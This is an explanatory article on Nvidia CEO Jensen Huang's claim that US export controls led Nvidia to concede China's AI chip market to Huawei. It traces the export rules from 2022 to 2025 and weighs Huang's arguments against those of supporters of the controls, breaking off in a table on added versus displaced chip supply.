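# Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia has largely ceded China's AI chip market to Huawei

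## The chips, the companies and the US export rules up to 2025

On 20 May 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, told CNBC that his company had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to the Chinese technology company Huawei, eWeek's *Jensen Huang* reported. Huang blames US export controls, which he says strengthened the Chinese chip industry that Washington wanted to hold back.

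A few weeks later, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) also described Huawei and other Chinese companies overtaking Nvidia in their home market. People disagree about how far this shift goes and who caused it. Their argument is hard to follow without some idea of what these chips do, who makes them, and what Washington banned at each point between 2022 and 2025.

### What an AI chip does

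An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic behind AI models. A neural network, the kind of program that runs a chatbot or an image generator, stores what it has learned as billions of numbers called weights. It multiplies its input by those weights and adds up the results. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with many small cores can do many at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) have tens of thousands of such cores, according to the annual report it filed in February 2026. Nvidia first sold GPUs for video game graphics. They are now used in AI for training, which sets the weights by running through large amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users.

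Engineers measure a chip's arithmetic speed in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and petaflops (thousands of teraflops). The speed depends on how many bits each number takes up, since a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's *2022 annual report* (2022) credited the H100, then its newest chip, with "four petaflops of AI power", but that figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. At 16 bits and without the shortcut, the H100 reaches just under one petaflop.

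A chip's speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can fetch from memory each second. The chip keeps a model's weights in memory beside the processor and has to fetch them before it can multiply anything. In inference, memory bandwidth is often a tighter limit than arithmetic speed, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip reads essentially all the weights for every token. For example, a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights once and can give a single user at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast it multiplies. Operators can serve many users with each pass through the weights, which makes arithmetic speed matter more, but memory bandwidth still limits output.

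High-bandwidth memory (HBM) widens this channel. Manufacturers stack memory chips, wire them together vertically and mount the stack next to the processor. Every advanced AI chip now uses HBM. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply.

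The links between chips also matter, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after each step before any of them can continue. Slow links leave all of them idle. Nvidia sells its own fast link, NVLink, and networking equipment that lets hundreds of thousands of GPUs work much like one computer. US officials have at different times based export limits on arithmetic speed, link speed and memory bandwidth, and Nvidia has often responded by reducing whichever one officials were limiting and keeping the rest.

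### The companies and their software

Nvidia designs chips and the systems around them, but other companies manufacture them, mainly TSMC of Taiwan. Huawei, best known for phones and telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend line of AI chips and once used TSMC too. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs, on the grounds that TSMC's factories rely on American equipment. Huawei has since depended on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which CSIS treats as more or less the only Chinese company able to make such chips.

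Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which SMIC cannot buy. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, a technique called multipatterning. It uses this technique to make Huawei's AI chips at the 7-nanometer level, several generations behind the most advanced manufacturing.

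Software keeps customers on a chip at least as much as speed does. Programmers use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, which the company introduced in 2006 and which includes a programming language extension, a compiler, and libraries of routines for common operations such as multiplying matrices. Most AI developers never write CUDA directly. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's routines, and they notice CUDA only when something is missing or slow. Nvidia counts more than 7.5 million developers who use CUDA and its other tools. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. Code tuned for CUDA does not run on an Ascend, so a company that switches has to port its programs, replace any routines that CANN lacks, and find the new bugs. This work discourages Chinese developers from leaving Nvidia, but it would also discourage them from returning once they had moved to Huawei,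 which is why Huang cares about developers as well as sales.

### October 2022: arithmetic and link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its main tool is a list of items that exporters need a licence to send to particular countries. BIS can announce in advance that it will normally refuse a licence, a policy called a presumption of denial, which in practice works as a ban.

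Nvidia first learned of the restrictions on 26 August 2022, when the US government informed it by letter that it now needed a licence to export its A100 chip and the upcoming H100 to China or Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported that the company could lose $400 million in sales in that quarter alone.

The general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave as its reasons China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design (nuclear weapons included) and surveillance. A chip fell under the control if it met two conditions together:

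- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions;
- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The rule multiplies operations per second by bit length so that headline speeds quoted at different bit lengths can be compared. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800, which is the threshold. Speed gained by skipping zeros does not count. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. It exceeded the computing threshold by 4% and exactly met the one for link speed, so officials had evidently set the thresholds to cover it. The H100 far exceeded both.

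The rule also applied to chips made outside the United States with American tools and software, which include nearly everything Nvidia sells.

The rules applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could legally sell chips that met just one. It quickly brought out the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, an H100 with its links cut in the same way. Both matched the originals in the arithmetic that matters most for AI. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. BIS came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

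### October 2023: arithmetic and density

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped link speed as a criterion. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which kept the title of the first rule, replaced the old pair of conditions with a new pair. A chip had to meet both of the old conditions to be restricted, but meeting either of the new ones was enough. The first was the old arithmetic score of 4,800, renamed total processing performance. That condition alone was enough to restrict the A800 and H800.

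The second condition dealt with smaller chips. Buyers could get round a limit on single chips by buying more, weaker ones, and CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the threshold to 1,600 for this reason. A flat cut would also have restricted gaming chips and old data center chips that nobody meant to control. So BIS added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the processor silicon in square millimeters, excluding memory stacks. A high density marks a modern, efficient chip. A data center chip now needed a full licence if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. For chips in a band below these limits, exporters had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced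 Computing Semiconductors*, the press release for the new rules, the density test was meant "to preempt future workarounds".

The same package extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it wanted the chips delivered. It did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips from foreign cloud companies, a gap CSET pointed out at the time.

By the spring of 2024 Nvidia was selling a new chip for China, the H20. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. It can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance score of 2,368. Dividing the score by the area gives a density of about 2.9. Both figures keep it well clear of the full licence requirement. The middle band began at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density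 above 1.6, and at a score of 1,600 for chips with a density above 3.2. The H20's score is 32 points too low for the first test, and its density is about 10% too low for the second. Leaving the silicon at full size helped, because the disabled parts still count as area and lower the density.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later said that the company had sold the H20 with the Biden administration's approval (*NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The administration let Nvidia keep selling the chip until its term ended in January 2025.

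### Chipmaking tools and memory

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own, and BIS had restricted both from the start. The October 2022 rule required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which for processors meant the 16- and 14-nanometer level or finer. It also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting such production, even when the goods involved were not American. The October 2023 package extended the controls to more types of machine.

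The largest expansion of the controls came on 2 December 2024. *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tool, and 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. Some of the new controls targeted multipatterning, the technique SMIC uses to make advanced chips without EUV machines. BIS also claimed authority over foreign-made equipment containing even one chip from a factory that uses American tools, which in 2024 meant practically all foreign-made equipment. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, home to the main foreign toolmakers, as long as those countries kept equivalent rules.

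The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which explains the new controls, contains material that both sides of the dispute over Huang's claim can use. It says Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry "for decades", so the wish to do without foreign suppliers was older than any of these rules. It also cites evidence that China was responding to the existing restrictions by funding research, new factories and domestic toolmakers.

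The December rule also controlled HBM for the first time. Until then, Huawei had bought its HBM from the same companies as everyone else, mostly from Samsung. BIS measured memory bandwidth density, the gigabytes per second that a stack delivers divided by its area in square millimeters. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* quotes the control list as starting at 2, while CSIS puts the threshold at 3.3. The figures differ because BIS created an exception for less advanced HBM, announced in the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Stacks between the two figures can go to China on strict conditions, including that the buyer does not put them in AI chips. Above 3.3, the presumption of denial applies. According to an assessment CSIS cites, HBM2, a type from 2016, is the latest type still permitted.

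These measures targeted Huawei's supply of parts and SMIC's ability to make the processors. They did not stop the sale of any Nvidia product, and Nvidia continued to sell the H20.

### April 2025: the H20

The 2023 formula covered only arithmetic and silicon area. Nvidia's published specifications show what it left out. In the table, "barred" means that an exporter needs a licence and should expect a refusal.

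| Chip | Arithmetic speed at 16 bits (teraflops) | Total processing performance | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Status for China, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Licence required since April 2025, some granted from August |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Barred since 2022 |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Barred |
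| B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | Barred |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But it has more and faster memory than the H100, and its links are as fast as the ones BIS forced Nvidia to cut in 2022. In the example of the 70-gigabyte model, the H20 reads the weights in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 21, so a single user would get answers sooner from the H20. With many users at once, the H100 is faster. Whether the H20 was a harmless product or a serious one therefore depended on what Chinese companies wanted it for. Inference took up a growing share of the work as the industry moved toward models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

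On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The previous formula had ignored these properties. Nvidia had no obvious next step, because a chip with slower arithmetic, memory and links could hardly compete with Huawei's.

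Nvidia had H20 chips in stock and more on order, and the US government gave it no grace period to sell them. The H20 had no market outside China. In its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments. It had warned in mid-April of a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune's *Nvidia manages sales beat despite China restrictions hanging over AI chip giant* (2025).

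People often confuse the $4.5 billion charge with Nvidia's figures for H20 sales made or missed. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the notice arrived, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth before the quarter ended, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter. The charge is a cost, the value of chips and commitments that Nvidia no longer expected to turn into money. It reduced the company's adjusted gross margin from 71.3% to 61.0%, yet total revenue for the quarter still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion. Nvidia could absorb the loss, but it had lost its only competitive data center product for China.

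The US government was loosening other rules in the same months. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that would have sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

### Summer 2025: licences for a share of revenue

The strict ban on the H20 lasted about three months. In July Huang met President Trump in Washington and then traveled to Beijing, where he told customers that Nvidia was applying to sell the H20 again. Nvidia announced that the US government had assured the company it would grant the licences. Nvidia also promised a new chip for China, an RTX PRO model for factories and logistics that complied with the export rules.

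In August, the US government began issuing licences for sales to certain customers in China. US officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from those sales, which was an unusual condition. H20 sales in the quarter before the ban were $4.6 billion, and 15% of that would be about $690 million. The government never published a regulation codifying the arrangement, so it rested on an understanding between the administration and Nvidia.

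The export thresholds did not change. The H20 still needed a licence, and Nvidia still could not sell the H100, H200 or Blackwell chips in China. The payment did not change what an H20 can compute, and any danger from its memory bandwidth was the same in August as in April, so the reversal is easier to explain as a decision about trade than as a new finding about security. It gives some support to Nvidia's frequent complaint that no one can plan a product around rules that change this fast. By then Nvidia had designed three generations of chips for China, and later decisions in Washington had closed the market to each of them, though only temporarily for the third.

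Nvidia's business in China did not recover after the US licensed sales there. *What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Nvidia has left China out of its revenue forecasts since August 2025, when the licences started, citing uncertainty over regulation in both the US and China.

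## What Huang said and the argument behind it

Nvidia still excluded China from its forecasts when it reported its results on 20 May 2026. Quarterly revenue had risen 85% in a year, from $44.06 billion to $81.62 billion. Huang spoke to CNBC's Sara Eisen the same day, and Ubirata Online (2026) reposted CNBC's article on the interview. He called Chinese demand "quite large" and Huawei "very, very strong". He said Huawei would very likely follow a record year with an extraordinary one, and that other Chinese chip companies were also doing well "because we've evacuated that market". He added, "We've really largely conceded that market to them."

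CNBC and eWeek both took "them" to mean Huawei, but in context Huang seems to have meant Huawei and the smaller Chinese chipmakers he had just mentioned. He also said he had told investors to "expect nothing" on approvals to sell advanced chips in China. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026) quotes a more specific reason from Kress, the finance chief, on the earnings call, which shows that by May American rules were no longer the only obstacle. The US government had approved licences for the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

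Huang had used the verb "concede" before his May remark. On 15 April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published an interview with him, about 37 minutes of which concern China. Huang complained that US policy was making the country give up the world's second largest computing market. "We shouldn't concede it," he said. "If we lose it, we lose it." In this usage, a company concedes a market when it leaves without a contest and loses one when a competitor beats it. In May, Huang was therefore admitting that Nvidia had given up the market and accusing Washington of taking it out of the competition, not saying that Huawei had beaten it.

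In mid-October he sounded more hopeful, telling Fortune that the opportunity in China was "large and growing" and that Nvidia "could be of great service" to the local market, as Nusca reports. The two interviews mostly fit together, because the October remark is about how much computing power Chinese companies want, which Huang had also called large in May, while the May remark is about who supplies it. In October he still refused to give shareholders any guidance on China sales, and he expected a "natural tension" between Washington and Beijing to last a long time. Only the finality of "conceded" does not fit, since the word describes Nvidia's sales in China rather than its intentions, and the company went on lobbying for access.

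Huang used the word "cede" in prepared remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him as writing that the US could not repeat its mistake with 5G mobile networks and "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". This warning was about the rest of the world, which he thinks America can still keep, whereas in May he was describing China's own market, which was already gone. He argues that losing the Chinese market leads to losing the others.

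### Earlier statements that the controls backfired

Huang had been making this case for at least a year and a half. On the earnings call of 28 May 2025, seven weeks after the H20 restriction, he put China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry". He argued on the same call that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne. That month he also discussed the controls with the technology newsletter Stratechery. The introduction to *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025) lists among its topics why the US approach put both America's and Nvidia's long-term control at risk.

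In April 2026 Huang told Patel that the controls were a policy mistake that had "accelerated" China's chip industry and forced Chinese AI developers to concentrate on Chinese chip designs, though he still thought it was "not too late" to reverse course. In an interview with the Associated Press before the end of June, he said that Nvidia had been "competing just fine" until the controls, with about 95% of the market by his count, and that its Chinese rivals had since become "giants" (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026)).

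In these statements, Huang claims that Chinese chipmakers have grown since the controls began and that the controls caused the growth. Sales and production figures can settle the first claim. The second depends on what Beijing and Chinese companies would have done without the controls, but Huang usually treats the growth itself as proof.

### AI as a five-layer cake

Huang often describes the AI industry as a "five-layer cake". From the bottom up, the layers are energy, chips, infrastructure (data centers and networks), models and applications. He uses the metaphor for two purposes.

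Huang defines winning in AI more broadly than most Americans who debate China policy, who focus on which country will have the most capable model and how soon. He told Fortune that America should compete at every layer, "not just the model layer". He thinks the application layer matters most in the end, because the countries that use AI most widely will gain most from it. On this view, a rule that keeps American chips out of China to slow Chinese models sacrifices one American industry for another. He asked Patel why one layer should lose an entire market so that another could benefit.

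Huang also uses the layers to argue that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A country short of electricity needs chips that do a lot of work per watt, while a country with plenty can run a larger number of worse chips. He says China has fully powered data centers standing empty, so its companies could get the same result by connecting four or ten times as many Chinese chips. This works only if China can manufacture that many.

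### The argument step by step

Put together from these interviews and statements, the case for selling runs as follows:

1. Chinese companies will buy AI chips on a very large scale, whoever sells them.
2. If American companies cannot sell, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get these customers without having to win them, and the revenue pays for better chips and larger factories.
3. Chinese developers who can no longer get Nvidia's chips stop writing for CUDA and build up the software for Huawei's.
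4. Huawei then exports its chips, along with Chinese AI models that run best on them, and other countries adopt both.
5. China already has enough computing power for the military and other security uses that Washington fears, so withholding Nvidia's chips buys little safety.
6. The controls therefore cost the United States more than they cost China.

Few dispute the demand in step 1. Huang estimates that China makes up about 40% of the world's technology industry. But Nvidia could meet that demand only if Beijing let Chinese companies buy its chips, and Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted H200 sales, according to AsiaOne.

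To support step 2, Huang cites Huawei's record year and the stock market listings of a number of Chinese chip companies. In the December remarks he described China as a protected market in which Huawei could expand its scale, its technologies and its standards. Protection can help a chipmaker because chipmaking has very high fixed costs, so a company with guaranteed customers can spend more on the next design. It also learns from the faults those customers report. Huang's evidence is weaker than this reasoning, because Huawei also sells phones and network equipment, and a record year for the whole company is little evidence of how its AI chips are doing. When Patel asked how many AI chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered "Millions", without giving a source.

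Huang's argument centers on developers. He says that half the world's AI developers are in China, and that they are the most important thing Nvidia has. Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese brands now dominate both markets. Huang replied that drivers can easily switch car brands, while computing platforms are hard to replace. He cited the x86 and ARM processor designs, which have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. Patel's better counterexample was Anthropic, an American AI company that runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang conceded that this was possible but said it took a lot of work.

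Porting programs between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips takes work, which discourages developers from switching in either direction. A ban forces Chinese companies to make the first switch, so Huang can consistently argue that software will keep their developers on Huawei's chips even though it didn't keep them on Nvidia's. This reasoning holds for companies that have lost access to Nvidia's chips. It is weaker for those that can still rent them abroad, since their developers can keep using CUDA.

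Step 4, the one Huang cares about most, extends the argument beyond China. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. Today those models mostly run on Nvidia's chips. If their developers tuned them for Huawei's chips instead, buyers in India, Africa or the Middle East who wanted the models to work without extra setup would have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for its open models, released one on Huawei's chips first.

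Patel doubted that Huawei could compete abroad, because Nvidia will soon be on manufacturing processes several generations finer than SMIC's 7-nanometer process, and foreign buyers, unlike Chinese ones, can choose between the two companies. Huang replied that manufacturing is only a small part of performance. Between Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell, he said, the transistors improved by about 75% while the whole system became 50 times better. But if most of the gain comes from chip design, networking and software, Nvidia's strengths in those areas would also help it against Huawei in every export market. Huang's comparison shows that a company can improve performance a great deal on an old process, but not that Huawei will do so.

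The 5G comparison only partly supports this step of the argument. Huawei grew large at home before it sold network equipment around the world, which is the path Huang fears for AI chips. But a ban on selling to China did not cause American makers to lose the network equipment business. They had largely left it by 2011, when Motorola sold its network unit to Nokia Siemens Networks, and the US did not restrict sales to Huawei until 2019.

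### Whether China already has enough computing power

The longest disagreement in the April interview was over step 5. Patel's example was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced and was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. He asked whether it would threaten the United States if Chinese companies or the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

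Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China has in abundance. He said China's 7-nanometer chips were "essentially Hopper", and that developers had trained most current models on Hopper. The comparison somewhat overstates the Chinese chips, since TSMC makes Hopper on a finer process and Nvidia's 7-nanometer chip was the older A100. His main point was that China already had more than enough computing power for the danger Patel described, so withholding more chips would not prevent it.

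Patel did not accept that there was a threshold. He argued that at any level, more computing power trains a better model and runs more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. Computing power also affects timing, because if an American company reaches a dangerous capability first, other American companies get some months to repair their software before anyone in China can exploit it. Huang called this kind of reasoning extreme because it seemed to him to assume that China would otherwise have no computing power at all, but Patel's argument depends only on additional chips making some difference.

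Other things Huang said in the same conversation make the threshold claim harder to defend. He said the United States has 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else in the world. If that is even roughly right, a shortage of chips is holding China back a great deal. Patel asked how Nvidia could be sure of beating Huawei in China if China would manage just as well without Nvidia. Huang said buyers without a better choice take the only one they have. That answer is consistent, but it means Nvidia's chips would leave Chinese developers better off, and Patel pressed him on this. Huang first said the chips were better mainly because they were easier to program. Then he said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

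That reply changes Huang's argument, and probably makes it more believable. He no longer needs to show that sales add nothing to China's capabilities, only that what they add matters less than what America gains in revenue, developers and standards. But neither man tried to estimate either side of that comparison. When Patel asked him directly to acknowledge the potential downside of selling, Huang described the potential downside of not selling.

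Huang proposes talks to address the danger itself. He told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should discuss what not to use AI for, and he argued again for dialogue on AI safety in an interview recorded in October (EconoTimes' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety* (2026)). An agreement from such talks would not depend on who sells chips to whom, so it is compatible with either keeping or lifting the controls.

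### What Huang would keep back

Huang accepts limits on chip sales to China. At a Milken Institute conference in May 2026, he said that China should not have Nvidia's latest AI chips, according to Wccftech. He told Patel that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, was for the United States. His *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December says that America should always get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than any other country. It adds that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply.

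This brings Huang closer to his opponents than his language suggests, but it leaves a difficulty. The chips he would sell have to be good enough that Chinese developers choose them over Huawei's and stay on CUDA, but weak enough that China gains little from them. The better Nvidia's chip is compared with Huawei's, the more it strengthens Nvidia's position and the more it adds to China's computing power. As Huawei improves, Nvidia would have to offer newer chips to stay ahead, so the limit that Huang accepts would have to keep rising.

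### Others who make the case

AsiaOne reports that members of the Trump administration back the argument. The administration has also acted in line with it by licensing the H200 in exchange for a 25% cut, though the money was also a motive. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's technological edge. A government could keep those controls and still allow sales of finished chips to China. If Huang is right about protected markets, that combination would hold Huawei back more than banning both.

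Outside government, Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project, who does not sell chips, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (2026), he complains that the public debate ignores the possibility that the controls are "bad for US technology leadership". He thinks limits on computing power can work only if they extend to more and more of the digital economy. He also points to the $47 billion state chip fund that China launched in May 2024 and to Beijing's efforts to steer companies away from Nvidia. Both facts can count against Huang's argument, because they suggest China wanted its own chip industry regardless of what Washington did.

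Some news outlets treat the causal claim as settled. ChinaTechNews said in its headline for the Associated Press's June story that US export controls "boost local chipmakers". ABC News ran the same story but said in its headline only that local chipmakers were taking the lead, which is all that sales figures can show.

To persuade Washington, Huang has to argue that chip sales will keep China dependent, which also gives Beijing a reason to refuse them. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial company Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, saying it wants to "hook" China to gain power over it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times read Huang's December remarks in much the same way. Its editorial *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026) says that his basic objectives are broadly those of the lawmakers who want tighter restrictions on sales.

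### The objection from self-interest

Nvidia would earn a great deal from what Huang recommends, since China once brought in at least a fifth of the company's data center revenue. In her November 2026 Straits Times column, *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window*, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that "run-of-the-mill self-interest" had been an easy explanation for his advocacy.

Huang's financial interest doesn't make his argument false, but it is a good reason to look for other evidence where he is the main source, as he is on Huawei's shipments and on what Chinese customers would do if they had a choice. It also makes his praise of Huawei less convincing than a chief executive's praise of a competitor usually is. Such praise normally hurts the speaker's own company, but Huang's helps his case, since a strong Huawei is his main evidence that the controls have failed.

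The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a sharper criticism in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He accuses Huang of assuming that whatever is good for Nvidia is good for America, so that a model running on Nvidia's chips counts as a win regardless of who built it or what it does. Patel had challenged this assumption in the interview by asking how it would help the United States if a Chinese company found the vulnerabilities in American software first, using Nvidia hardware. Huang agreed that it would not be good, and said, "So let's not let it happen." Sales and production figures cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the United States should want. Someone could accept every factual step in Huang's argument and still think that a lead in models matters more than a share of China's chip market.

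Huang suspects his opponents of self-interest too. He told Patel that the United States was giving up the Chinese market "all for the benefit of one company". He apparently meant Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the best-known supporters of the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese model developers and gains if they are short of chips, so its arguments need the same checking as Nvidia's.

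## The case for keeping the controls

The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to license the H200 for sale to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos a month later, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the decision "crazy" and likened it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

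He explained his reasons more fully in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers chip controls the most direct way to prevent this, because China makes too few chips of its own. He concluded, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China."

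Amodei wrote in the same statement that protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". He was discussing a ban on Chinese open models, which he opposes even though it would have helped Anthropic. That counts somewhat in his favor, as does Nvidia's status as a major investor in Anthropic, noted in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic still has a commercial stake in the controls, so the case is better judged on the work of people who don't sell AI.

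*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, is the fullest written version of this case. It was published in December 2025, a week after the H200 announcement, and argued that Huawei was falling further behind Nvidia and that Huawei's weakness showed the controls were working. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

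The case for keeping the controls has four premises. What AI developers can do depends on how much computing power they have. Chinese chipmakers cannot meet Chinese demand, so Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power. China would pursue independence in chips regardless of what the United States sold. A lead in computing power matters most while AI is advancing quickly.

### Computing power and time

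Amodei bases the first premise on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as its developers use more computing power and data. Developers also need computing power for work other than training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, not for training or running its public models. Carnegie describes a cycle in which more chips lead to better products, which bring in revenue for more research. Huang sees the same kind of cycle in Huawei's chip sales.

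McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, electricity and everything else AI needs except chips. If so, chips are the only advantage America has to protect. China's DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, according to McGuire, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found Chinese state media openly acknowledging the country's shortage of high-end chips.

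The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, by McGuire's figures. If two countries' largest training runs both grow at that rate, but one country can use only a tenth as much computing power as the other, it will match any given training run about 19 months late. With a hundredth as much, the ratio Huang gave Patel, the delay is more than three years.

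Chinese models are fairly close behind American ones. Amodei himself says they can come within a few months of the best through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. A large lead in chips can therefore produce a much smaller lead in models. Amodei says distillation cannot bring China level with the United States, and he wants the government to crack down on it too. A country short of chips would also have trouble running even good models for many users at once. Still, distillation weakens the argument for the controls, and *WiredGov's AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip (2026)*, an expert comment from April, warned that hardware controls alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI.

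The premise about timing explains why supporters would accept large commercial losses for a lead of a year or two. If AI were advancing slowly, China could build its own factories in the meantime and the delay would hardly matter. Amodei expects rapid progress, and Analytics India Magazine quotes him asking listeners to imagine "100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner" in data centers under one country's control. He accepts that spreading American technology abroad may make sense for telecoms equipment, but thinks AI is too powerful for the same approach, which is in effect a reply to Huang's comparison with 5G. Anyone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept his argument.

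### Adding and displacing

Huang tends to treat each chip Nvidia sells in China as a lost sale for Huawei. Supporters of the controls say Chinese chipmakers can already sell everything they make, so Nvidia's chips would add to China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales.

Suppose that Chinese chipmakers can supply 40 units of computing power in a year and Nvidia is allowed to sell another 30. The effect of those 30 units depends on how much Chinese companies want to buy. The table assumes that they buy Nvidia's chips first.

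| Chinese demand | China's total without Nvidia | China's total with Nvidia | Added by Nvidia | Sales lost by Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

If China's demand for chips is 100, Nvidia's chips add to the country's computing power without displacing any Chinese chips. If demand is 40, they only replace Chinese chips, and total computing power doesn't increase.

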